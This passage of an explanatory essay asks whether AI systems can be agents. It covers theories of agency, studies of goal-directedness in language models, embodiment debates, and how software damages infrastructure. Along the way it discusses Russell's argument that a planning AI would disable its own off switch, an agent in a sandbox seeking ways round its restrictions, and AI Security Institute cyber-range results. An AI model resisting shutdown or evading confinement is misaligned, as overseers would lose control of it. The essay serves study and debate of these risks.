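|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Yes | Arguably | No | No, but closer |
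| Jaeger | No | Yes | Only through its people | No | No |
| Intention-based theories | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Dennett | Barely | Yes, in a simple way | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only with its designers | Only with its evolution | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if it adapts |
| Dung | Very little | Some | A lot | Little | Quite a lot |

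Few of these verdicts depend on whether the thing is alive. The bacterium is alive but has no intentions, so it is not an agent on the standard conception. A company is not an organism, yet Kenton and colleagues use a firm setting its prices as an ordinary example of an agent, because it would charge something else if its customers cared more or less about price. Tomczyk argues that the biological conditions offer a better way to show that groups are agents than the intention-based theory does. Someone who thinks agents must be alive may object that a company is made of living people and a data centre is not. That difference is real, but it concerns what the company is made of, and we recognise that a company pursues profit by watching what it does when a regulator blocks its first plan.

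The theories disagree about the AI agent largely because they differ on where a goal has to come from. Jaeger and Barandiaran and colleagues require the system's goals or standards to arise from its own effort to exist. For Dennett, Floridi and Sanders, and Kenton and colleagues, it doesn't matter who supplied the goal. Sileno and Zurek similarly write that evolution can hard-code purposes into living things, and designers into artefacts. The intention-based theorists disagree instead about whether a state that functions as a desire is a desire.

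The chatbot and the AI agent may run on the same model. The verdicts on their agency differ because developers have given the AI agent tools, a record of what it has done and a task that continues after the first reply. On the behavioural theories, agency therefore belongs to the whole set-up, and developers can increase or reduce it without changing the model's weights.

The behavioural theories are the relevant ones for someone worried about harm, because a defender wants to know whether a machine will try another route when the first is blocked. Jaeger can hold that no algorithm is a true agent and still accept that one might do this on somebody's behalf. His denial is about what such a system is, and he does not use it to argue that AI is safe. He wants people to discuss the dangers of existing AI tools.

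### No instinct to survive

The best argument that machines are safe because they are not alive is that they need not share animals' motives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the learning methods behind modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. Animals try to survive, and many social animals compete for dominance, because natural selection favoured ancestors that did. Computers did not evolve this way, so a machine could be highly intelligent without wanting to survive or to rule over anyone. LeCun said elsewhere that AI systems would not have such drives "unless we build these emotions into them".

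The argument is right about where animal instincts come from. It also corrects the common mistake of assuming that intelligence comes with ambition, jealousy and fear of death. People assume this because they have met intelligence mostly in other people. Jaeger agrees that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves, and this is one of his reasons for denying that they are agents.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun the same year in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which quotes him. Russell argues that a machine does not need an instinct to avoid being switched off, because it will fail to achieve its objective if somebody switches it off. Staying on is therefore a subgoal, a step towards whatever people asked for. "It's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead", he writes. He thinks that acquiring resources is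 likewise a subgoal of almost any objective.

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing a task if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will stop it first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it can disable the off switch without otherwise affecting the task, its chance rises to 90%. A program that compares plans and picks the one most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to survive and it has no need for feelings about being turned off.

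So the reply does not require the machine to have desires, but it does require much more than an objective. A thermostat has a target temperature, but nothing in it represents the possibility that someone will unplug it. The system must represent that people may stop it and that this would affect the result. It must also have an action available that would prevent them from stopping it, and it must rank its plans by how well they achieve the objective. The objective must not already penalize that action. Russell was writing about a superintelligent machine, which would presumably meet the requirements about knowledge and ability. Present systems may meet them only in part.

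The argument also does not apply to some objectives. A chatbot that answers one question has no further reason to stay on once it has answered. A system whose task was to shut down safely at six o'clock would fail if it stayed on later. Designers can try to write objectives that make a system accept interruption, though they may not succeed. The claim that almost any objective gives a reason to avoid being stopped is most convincing for long, open-ended tasks, which are also the tasks for which people most want AI agents.

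LeCun and Zador are still right that machines lack an animal's instinct to survive, and this matters in practice. That instinct works in nearly all circumstances, but a machine's reason to stay on lasts only as long as its task, and disappears if stopping would serve the task better. Similarly, a machine might take over extra computers to help it finish, but Russell's argument gives no reason to expect it to enjoy being in charge or to resent its owners. Its behaviour is therefore easier to change, because people can change the task. This is less reassuring if they cannot predict what the task will lead the machine to do, as Wiener's factory owner could not.

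Sileno and Zurek suggest another way that a machine could acquire something like an instinct. They compare reward maximisation in reinforcement learning to a self-preservation instinct that designers have hard-coded. The comparison is loose, since a program rewarded for finishing quickly gets no further reward for continuing to run. But it shows why LeCun's word "unless" matters, because designers choose what to reward and may build in a drive without meaning to.

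### Measuring goal-directedness

If the reply from subgoals depends on goal-directed behaviour, researchers can measure how much of it AI systems show. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". This separates it from ability. A weak student who tries everything she knows is more goal-directed than a brilliant one who hands in the first answer that occurs to him. Their score is

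goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance the model is capable of − random performance).

A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly. For example, if random choices would produce a tower averaging 15 centimetres and the model could build one of 18 centimetres using its full ability, a 17-centimetre tower would score (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

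Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model is capable of by breaking each task into parts and testing the parts separately. In one task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would take several readings and average them. The researchers first asked the model only to find the height of a block and recorded how accurate it was. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that accurately in the larger task.

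They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task at each number of blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated text saying that it should probably measure each block multiple times, then measured each one only once and built a poor tower. No model achieved the full score on the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall may be due to chance. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed well below its abilities.

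The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, at least within this world of blocks. Goal-directedness also differed from skill. When the researchers made some moves go wrong at random, no model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as they could. The researchers used only one simple environment, and companies have since replaced the models they tested with much more capable ones. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, because those often made up the environment's replies.

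A low score may not mean that a model has no goals, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how far each model pursued the goal in its instructions. Developers may also have trained a model to keep answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model had to find its way to a goal square on a grid, one step at a time. It did this ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. In a test set covering this range, the share of moves that were the best available fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids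 to 66.6% in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as preferring to go right.

The researchers then blocked the way to the goal with a locked door and put the key elsewhere on the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Its instructions explained what the key and door were for, but it collected the key only because the route to the goal required it. This is a small example of Russell's reasoning about subgoals, with a key in place of the off switch.

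When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On another grid, with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on that grid, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys are associated with progress in games. If so, a language model can behave as if it were pursuing something because people in its training text pursue it. That text also contains many people and fictional robots who do not want to die. LeCun and Zador's argument from evolution would not rule out a model that had learned by imitation to act as if it did not want to die.

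To find out what lay behind the model's wrong moves, Arghal and colleagues trained a separate small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction got only about 70% of squares right, but it usually put the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been heading for its goal with a poor map. However, the model's moves as a whole fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which weakens this evidence. Altering the internal activity at a single layer also did not change the model's choices, so the researchers have not shown that the reconstructed map guides its behaviour.

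Neither experiment gave a model the chance to avoid being stopped, so they bear on Russell's assumptions but don't directly test his conclusion. A model can take a detour to reach a goal, as the locked door showed, and nobody would say that it was alive or wanted the key. But Russell's argument also assumes a machine that takes every step that improves its chances, and most of the models in the block experiment did not take a few extra measurements. Everitt and colleagues regard this lack of effort as partly desirable, because many ethical rules depend on people not using every available means to an end. They also note that developers have plenty of incentives to train it away, since customers want a system that finishes the job.

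## Can something shut in, or without a body, still have agency?

A pianist in a prison cell with no piano still has the skill to play but lacks the instrument. Philosophers often say that she has the general ability to play but not the specific ability, meaning the power to play here and now. The popular claim that a machine cannot act because it sits in a building treats these two abilities as the same. Confinement takes away opportunities to act, but it may not take away the capacity to use them.

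### A man who could blink

Jean-Dominique Bauby edited the French magazine *Elle* until a stroke in December 1995 left him with locked-in syndrome. People with this condition are awake and can think, but have lost control of nearly all their muscles. Bauby could move his left eyelid. A helper recited the alphabet, starting with the most common letters in French, and he blinked when she reached the one he wanted. An average word took about two minutes. He composed and memorized passages of his memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, before dictating them. The book came out in March 1997, a few days before he died.

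Bauby was clearly the author of the book. Although paralysis slowed him, he could still plan chapters and choose words. But he depended completely on somebody watching his eye. If nobody had noticed that he could blink, he would have had the same intentions and no way to carry them out.

The comparison with a machine fails in an important respect, because Bauby had spent 43 years in a working body. He knew what he was writing about from having walked, eaten and held his children. His case shows that a person can keep agency after losing almost all movement, but not that something could acquire agency without ever having moved. It also gives no reason to think a machine has intentions, since we already knew that Bauby had them. The comparison also understates what a machine could do, because Bauby managed about 30 words an hour and a language model can produce that many in a second or so.

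### Orders from prison

The leaders of the Primeiro Comando da Capital (First Command of the Capital, or PCC) had far more reach than Bauby. Prisoners founded this gang in the prisons of São Paulo state, Brazil. In May 2006, as the state was moving 765 PCC members to a maximum-security prison, prisoners rebelled across the state and gunmen outside attacked police stations, banks and buses. The city of São Paulo, the largest in South America, came to a halt because people were afraid to leave home.

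Counts of the violence differ. Amnesty International (2006) reported 299 attacks in São Paulo state and 82 prison riots in several states. Adorno and Salla (2007), in *Organized criminality in prisons and the attacks of the PCC*, counted 73 prison rebellions in São Paulo state, and Harvard Law School's *Report documents role of state violence and corruption in organized crime* (2011) gives 74. Coroners' records show that gunfire killed 439 people in the state between 12 and 20 May, but the gang did not kill all of them. According to the Harvard report, which summarises a five-year study with the Brazilian group Justiça Global, 43 state officials died, and 122 of the killings showed signs of being executions by police officers, many of them in reprisal.

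There is good evidence that the leaders directed the attacks from prison, though it is stronger for the leadership as a whole than for any one man. Adorno and Salla describe a system of mobile phones, clandestine telephone exchanges and messengers, and note that the gang could start many rebellions at once and call them off soon afterwards. They also warn that not enough was known about Marcola, the man usually considered its top leader. The Harvard study, which drew on hundreds of interviews and thousands of pages of records, concluded that PCC leaders coordinated the assault, largely in retaliation for police officers kidnapping and abusing their relatives to extract bribes.

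A police official later testified that the government had sent him to meet Marcola in a maximum-security prison to end the attacks, as Hisayasu (2015) reported in *O Estado de S. Paulo*. The state has admitted the conversation but always denied making a deal. In *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance*, Lessing and Denyer Willis (2019) analysed hundreds of documents seized from the PCC, which record how it ran its drug business and disciplined its members from behind bars. The documents are evidence of what the leaders could do, but not of who gave which order that May.

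The leaders had also been in prison during an earlier uprising, in February 2001, when prisoners rebelled in 29 institutions at once. That violence stayed mostly inside the prisons. Adorno and Salla argue that the 2006 violence spread beyond them because the PCC had by then built a solid network of support outside.

The PCC's leaders needed years to build a following that obeyed them out of loyalty, fear or money, and a machine in a data centre has no such following. Software will carry out an AI system's instructions without any of these motives, but only if somebody has connected the two. The prisons were also badly sealed, since prisoners had phones and some officials were corrupt. A defender of confinement can fairly reply that the leaders would have had almost no power if no messages could get in or out of their cells. The case is therefore a reason not to rely on physical confinement,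 but it provides little evidence about how well network isolation would work.

### Why a mind might need a body

Bauby and the PCC leaders all began with human bodies. Some philosophers and engineers have argued that a computer that never had a body could not become intelligent enough to act well in the world.

Descartes thought we could always tell a machine from a mind because a machine has a limited number of states, while a mind can cope with endless new situations. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found this argument weak because a modern computer has an enormous number of possible states. He proposed instead that a computer, or even a human brain kept in a bottle, might fail in new situations because understanding a situation depends on being able to do things in it.

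Dreyfus's argument starts from perception. The features we perceive in an object depend on what we take it to be, so we do not recognise it by ticking them off. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust if we think the apple is wax, and like moisture if we think it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake briefly tastes neither, until she realises it is milk. Dreyfus argued that these expectations come from bodily skills. To learn what silk feels like, we have to learn how to move a hand across it. We can then use the skill in new ways, such as recognising a rough surface with a foot instead of a hand. He thought a computer has to build up the whole from separate, definite facts, and would need an endless supply of them.

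Giving the machine wheels and an arm would not solve the problem. A programmer has to calculate where the arm and the block are in space, but people move without working out any geometry. We reach to scratch our ear and our back in completely different ways, even though the two spots may be close together. Dreyfus accepted that people could build an artificial agent with a body out of parts sufficiently like ours, but he denied that a digital computer running a program of rules could control one.

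Dreyfus attracted fierce criticism at the time. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, chose as the best of Dreyfus's "curious arguments" the suggestion that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played table tennis against people. Dreyfus also thought further progress in speech recognition was unlikely when machines could distinguish between 20 and 100 sound patterns, but phones can now transcribe speech from people whose voices they have not heard before.

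He was right about much of the research he criticised, which tried to write intelligence down as explicit rules. The systems that succeeded learned from huge numbers of examples, and they use the surrounding words to identify a sound. In that respect they are closer to his description of human hearing than to the programs he attacked. But they have no bodies, so they are evidence against his claim that using context in this way requires one.

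The roboticist Rodney Brooks also thought that AI research had neglected the body, but he drew a more practical conclusion. Early mobile robots such as Shakey, built in the late 1960s, mapped the room with their sensors, planned a route and then moved. They were extremely slow and worked in specially arranged rooms where little moved. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, summed up his alternative as "The world is its own best model." The robots he built kept checking their sensors and reacted to what was there.

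Brooks distinguished being situated from being embodied, two properties that people often confuse. A situated system deals with its current surroundings instead of an abstract description. An embodied system has a physical body and immediately senses the results of its own movements. Brooks insisted on a body for two reasons. First, researchers who test a program only in simulation can fool themselves about how well it would cope. Second, a system's symbols are meaningless unless they are tied to something outside it. Someone who had never encountered any of the things words refer to could not learn what the words mean from a dictionary, because it explains words with more words. Brooks concluded that nothing means anything to an agent unless the agent keeps perceiving the world and taking part in it.

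Brooks complained that a traditional AI program solved one problem after another in a world without continuity, surprises or history. That description fits a chatbot that answers one question, but not an AI agent that spends hours on a task, finds that a command has failed and tries something else. Such an agent is situated, although it lacks the kind of body Brooks had in mind.

### Software as a place to act

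The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a similar point in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), a reply to Brooks. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An operating system or a database is also a real environment.

Etzioni and his students at the University of Washington had built a softbot, or software robot, called Rodney. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) described it in more detail and defined a softbot as a program that issues commands to a computer system and interprets the results. UNIX is an operating system that people control by typing commands. The command `ls` lists the files in a folder, so it works as one of the softbot's senses, while `mv` moves or renames a file, so it works as a hand. A user could tell Rodney to wait until midnight and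 then compress every file larger than 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week. Rodney worked out the steps, carried them out and tried another way if one failed.

Rodney could never have complete information about its environment, because there were too many files and other people kept moving and deleting them. It had to look things up as it went along, much as Brooks's robots did. The environment was also real in that mistakes had consequences. Suppose a user asked Rodney to find a file called "core-dump", intending to delete it. A program designed only to make the request come out true could rename the user's unfinished paper "core-dump", and the user could then delete the paper. To prevent this, Etzioni and colleagues gave Rodney a separate kind of goal, which required it to find something out without changing it.

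Other programs had a larger environment or used a computer more as people do. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a version that acted through email and file transfer and sensed through early search services. *User Interface Softbots* (St. Amant and Zettlemoyer, 2000) presents programs that read the pixels on a screen and worked the mouse and keyboard, serving as the "eyes and hands of an artificial user". An AI agent that operates a browser today does essentially the same.

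Etzioni was recommending a cheap and convenient way to do research, not trying to settle what agency is. Brooks could still say that Rodney did not know what a paper was, only that there was a file with that name. That may well be true, but the user would lose the paper either way. Lacking a body could even be an advantage. Etzioni and colleagues pointed out that a softbot could log in to another computer, copy itself there and start the copy, which no robot can do. The softbots they had built had only a few of the abilities they listed.

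### What if a body is necessary?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao uses embodiment to argue against the fear of a superintelligent machine with intentions of its own. He accepts ordinary engineering risks, such as a faulty update that disables a fleet of cars or trading algorithms that lose billions. But he argues that we can speak sensibly of a machine's intentions only if there is something it is like to be the machine, as there presumably is something it is like to be a bat.

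Rao thinks a body helps an agent distinguish itself from the world. A child learns to do this because she has a boundary, and because what happens to her body matters to her in a way that other things do not. A robot has a location and a boundary, and could have a body that it protects. A language model such as GPT-3, the OpenAI model he was discussing, learned from text and images collected from the internet. In his view, this material is a junk-heap of other people's records that does not describe the world coherently, so a model could not learn from it where the model ends and the world begins.

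His argument depends on the claim that only something with experiences can have goals, which many theories of agency reject. He jokes that a printed bus timetable thinks a thousand moves ahead, to show that looking ahead is not a sign of a mind. But a timetable stays the same when a road closes, while an AI agent planning a journey can read about the closure and choose another route. We can observe this difference without knowing whether either has experiences.

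Rao allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, so he does not limit the right kind of experience to robots. AlphaGo Zero had no body and no access to anything beyond the game, but its moves had results and it learned from them. Developers now train language models partly by letting them attempt tasks in software and rewarding success, which is much closer to AlphaGo Zero's training than to reading a junk-heap of text. So one of Rao's reasons for dismissing GPT-3 applies less well to its successors.

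Even if Rao or Dreyfus is right that only a system with a body can become a capable agent, it doesn't follow that people will fail to build capable AI agents. Many companies are building robots, and developers could also train a system to control a simulated body in a simulated world. If a body proved necessary, they would have a strong commercial reason to provide one.

Rao considers this possibility and thinks a dangerous superintelligence is about as likely to arise this way as ghosts are to turn out to be real. He gives little separate argument for odds that low. He could make the more modest claim that the need for bodies would slow development, because robots are expensive, break often and cannot learn faster than they can move. That would be some reassurance about timing, but it would not help much if a system learned in a body and somebody then copied its trained weights to a data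 centre.

### Taking the environment away

The effect of isolation on agency depends on which theory we accept. On the standard conception, which explains actions by intentions, isolation does not remove the capacity for agency. A prisoner whose letters the guards burn is still an agent, and so is a paralysed patient whose doctors wrongly believe he is unconscious. If an AI system has intentions, disconnecting it from a network does not remove them.

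Other theories treat agency as an interaction between a system and its surroundings. Floridi and Sanders require that the two affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues look for a system that is the source of what it does to its surroundings, like the bacterium swimming towards sugar. Brooks cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who observed that an ant's complicated path across a beach reflects the beach more than the ant. On these theories, a system with less around it has less agency, just as an ant on a bare table can do little of what it does on a beach.

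This supports the case for confinement less than it seems to, because a sandbox is also an environment. An AI agent in a sandbox can have files to read, programs to run and errors to correct, which is all that Rodney needed. The small OpenAI model that fetched a key to open a locked door did so on a simulated grid, where nothing it did affected anyone. A sandbox limits what an agent can affect outside it, but the agent can still pursue goals inside. The sandbox's restrictions are also part of the agent's environment, so if one of them blocks its task, a capable agent may look for a way round it, as it would with any other obstacle.

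Capacity is also harder to distinguish from opportunity in a machine. The pianist's skill is part of her, and the piano is a separate object that gives her the opportunity to use it. But on the behavioural theories, an AI agent's tools are part of the agent, so if an operator disconnects the browser, it is unclear whether the agent has lost an opportunity or a part of itself. Dreyfus discussed a similar case, a blind man with a cane. The man can notice the cane's weight and hardness by running his hand along it, but when he uses it to find the kerb, he stops noticing the cane and feels the kerb, as if the cane were part of his body.

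For someone worried about harm, how easily people can undo the change matters more. A blind man who loses his cane can buy another, but a pianist who loses her skill may need years to recover it. Disconnecting an AI agent's tools is like taking away the cane, because the operator can reconnect them in minutes and the model will be as capable as before.

Suppose engineers put a capable model on a computer in a sealed room with electricity but no keyboard, screen or network connection. They start it with some text in its memory, and it keeps processing its own outputs, which nobody ever sees. Under the intention-based theories, it may be like a person lying awake making plans. Floridi and Sanders's definition would exclude it because it does not interact with anything. The test that Kenton and colleagues proposed cannot be applied, because the model's actions have no outside effects that an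 experimenter could change. If the computer also simulated a world and let the model control a character there, the model could pass the test inside the simulation.

On every one of these theories, the defender of confinement is right that nothing this machine computes can hurt anyone while the room stays sealed. The machine can still use electricity and give off heat, but its computations are also of no use to anyone. To learn what it has worked out, someone must open the door and connect a screen, which gives the machine an output and a reader. It makes no difference to that reader whether the machine was already an agent or became one when she connected the screen.

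## How does software in a data centre cause physical and economic damage?

A computer in a sealed room harms nobody unless it is connected to something else. Decades ago, engineers connected computers to heavy machinery in waterworks, power stations and factories in order to run it. These computers form industrial control systems, which read sensors and operate physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps. If software in a distant building can send messages to such a system, it can do physical damage. Economic damage is easier to cause, because stopping the ordinary computers that airlines, banks and hospitals use to organise their work is often enough.

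### A pump and a tank

Suppose a town stores its drinking water in a tank 4 metres high, filled by a pump. A sensor measures the depth of the water and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer beside the pump. An engineer has set the controller to send a start command to the pump if the depth is below 1 metre and a stop command at 3 metres. The start command is only a weak electrical signal, but it closes a switch that feeds current to the pump's motor. Engineers call a part that turns a signal into movement an actuator. As the water rises, the sensor sends new readings and the controller checks them against the limits, usually many times a second.

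Suppose the sensor sticks at 2 metres while the pump is running. The controller never receives a reading of 3 metres, so it never stops the pump. If the water rises 5 centimetres a minute, the tank overflows 40 minutes later, and an operator who checks the screen before then sees a safe reading of 2 metres.

A false command can have the same result. If someone changes the upper limit from 3 metres to 5, the pump runs until water pours over the top, even though the sensor and controller both work correctly. In this case, an attentive operator could see the level rising. The pump responds the same way whether the new limit came from an engineer, an intruder or an AI agent.

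Engineers expect sensors and controllers to fail, so they add protection that doesn't depend on them. When water lifts a float near the top of the tank, the float can cut the motor's current without any software. An overflow pipe can carry the excess to a drain, and a worker can switch off the pump or close a valve by hand. No message from outside can override a purely mechanical device. But each device only guards against the failures its designer anticipated. If the sensor sticks at 2 metres while the town is using water faster than usual, the pump never starts and the tank runs dry, which the float at the top can't prevent.

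In December 2005, both layers of protection failed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, although nobody had attacked it. A gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol, and the separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. Petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people.

### From the office to the pump

Early controllers had no link to anything outside the plant, so anyone who wanted to interfere with the pump had to go there. Companies have since connected them so that one control room can watch dozens of unstaffed pumping stations and a contractor can correct a fault without a two-hour drive. Managers also want to see how much water the town is using, so companies link their office networks to the control room.

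An intruder could get in through these connections. Companies usually separate the office network from the control network with a barrier that lets only certain traffic through. The barrier fails if someone sets it up badly, or if an intruder steals the password of an engineer who is allowed through.

An AI agent could use such a route without special equipment. If its developers had given it a command line and it could reach the company's computers, it could send the same commands over the network that a human intruder would.

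### Natanz and the Ukrainian grid

People have already used software to break machinery inside a guarded building. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Centrifuges separate uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Stuxnet changed the speed of their rotors to damaging levels while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. Most researchers believe that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, though neither government has admitted it.

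The control network at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody must have carried Stuxnet in, most likely on a USB stick and perhaps without knowing it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran has never published a full account, so the estimate relies on what international inspectors saw of centrifuges being removed and installed.

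Stuxnet is strong evidence that software can cause physical damage without physical reach, but it also shows how difficult such damage can be. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz, and the plant still went on enriching uranium after the attack. The program also spread to tens of thousands of other computers but did them little harm, because it was designed to act only on a particular arrangement of machinery.

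The attack on Ukraine's electricity supply affected far more people for a much shorter time. On 23 December 2015, intruders used the control systems of three regional distribution companies to disconnect substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to a US Department of Homeland Security alert published two months later. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply everywhere within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to recover, and staff had to keep running parts of the network manually.

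Like the float switch in the tank, the manual equipment gave people a way to act that did not depend on the software. The journalist Kim Zetter, who reconstructed the attack for *Wired* in 2016, noted that many American distribution systems had no manual backup, so their operators might find recovery harder.

### When computers simply stop

Software can also cause widespread damage without operating any machinery. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects its customers' computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

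Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights worldwide that day. The aircraft worked, but the airlines could not check in passengers or track crews. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later checked 2,232 American hospitals for signs of disruption and found them at 759, including in some services that staff use directly to treat patients.

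CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand, one at a time. Nearly all were running again within about ten days.

In November 2026, several large systems failed within a week. The failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began when the contractor L3Harris was replacing a router, a device that directs traffic between networks. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, described it in testimony to Congress, reported in WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*. L3Harris technicians had failed to install the router at a remote site in Arkansas on 21 October. When they tried again on 13 November, a fault in the new fibre-optic line prevented the router from configuring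 itself properly. A technician "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of messages spread across the network over a backup copper line.

According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA's older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which is only 200 to 250 a second. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped departures across the country for almost five hours. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reported that controllers safely landed about 3,500 aircraft using the radio and radar that still worked. The stop contributed to more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and affected over 1.5 million passengers, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology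 Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

The exact cause is still disputed. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said it had asked the manufacturer to change the software. Travel Noire reports that the manufacturer's parent company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, denied receiving such a request, and that on 2 December the Transportation Secretary asked for an independent investigation. Both accounts describe an ordinary engineering fault.

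Microsoft's failure had begun a day earlier and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. A fix the company introduced in July contained a defect that caused no trouble for more than three months, until a routine switch sent extra traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting service, to servers that also handled email. About 14% of their capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. As some servers stopped responding, the system passed their work to the rest, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

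*Microsoft Outage Explained* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reported that the outage caused problems at hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer. The article also cites an outside estimate of about $7 billion in losses. Such estimates are rough because people can often catch up on a day's lost work, though a patient may not recover the time lost to a delayed operation.

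On 16 November, problems at JPMorgan Chase disrupted other banks' transactions with it. The bank blamed a software bug, according to Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026).

### Was AI behind the November outages?

That evening, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI might be responsible. He said a technology expert he would not name had told him that AI programs were rewriting code in older systems that could not keep up, and that one repair forced others, "like doing a change order on a house". Townhall found this especially convincing because the FAA had greatly expanded an AI program for managing airspace and routes three days before its network failed.

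A program that can edit code can introduce a fault where its developers did not expect one. But Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) points out that Mullin named no such program and offered no technical evidence that one was involved. The article also reports that the FAA's stop was not linked to the airspace program. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft described its outage as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and the company's later report again ruled out AI tools.

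Companies have an interest in how people understand their failures, so their denials are not conclusive. But their explanations are detailed and account for the failures without AI. Faulty cables and dormant bugs are also much more common than runaway programs. The outages are poor evidence that AI systems are already breaking infrastructure, but good evidence of how much damage a small software or network fault can do when many organisations depend on the same system.

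### What AI adds to an attack

Stuxnet and the Ukrainian attack took skilled people months or more to prepare. If an AI system could do much of that work, more people could attempt such attacks, and the system might conceivably attempt one without being told to. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far they can get through a cyberattack on their own. It uses ranges, which are simulated networks where experts have placed weaknesses that form a complete path for an attack. In a range called "The Last Ones", taking over a company's network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

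Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.

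A seven-step cyber range called "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the first version of Mythos Preview completed it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explained that both got stuck on the ordinary computers that come before the control system. Their failures therefore gave little evidence about whether they could manipulate industrial equipment. The newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

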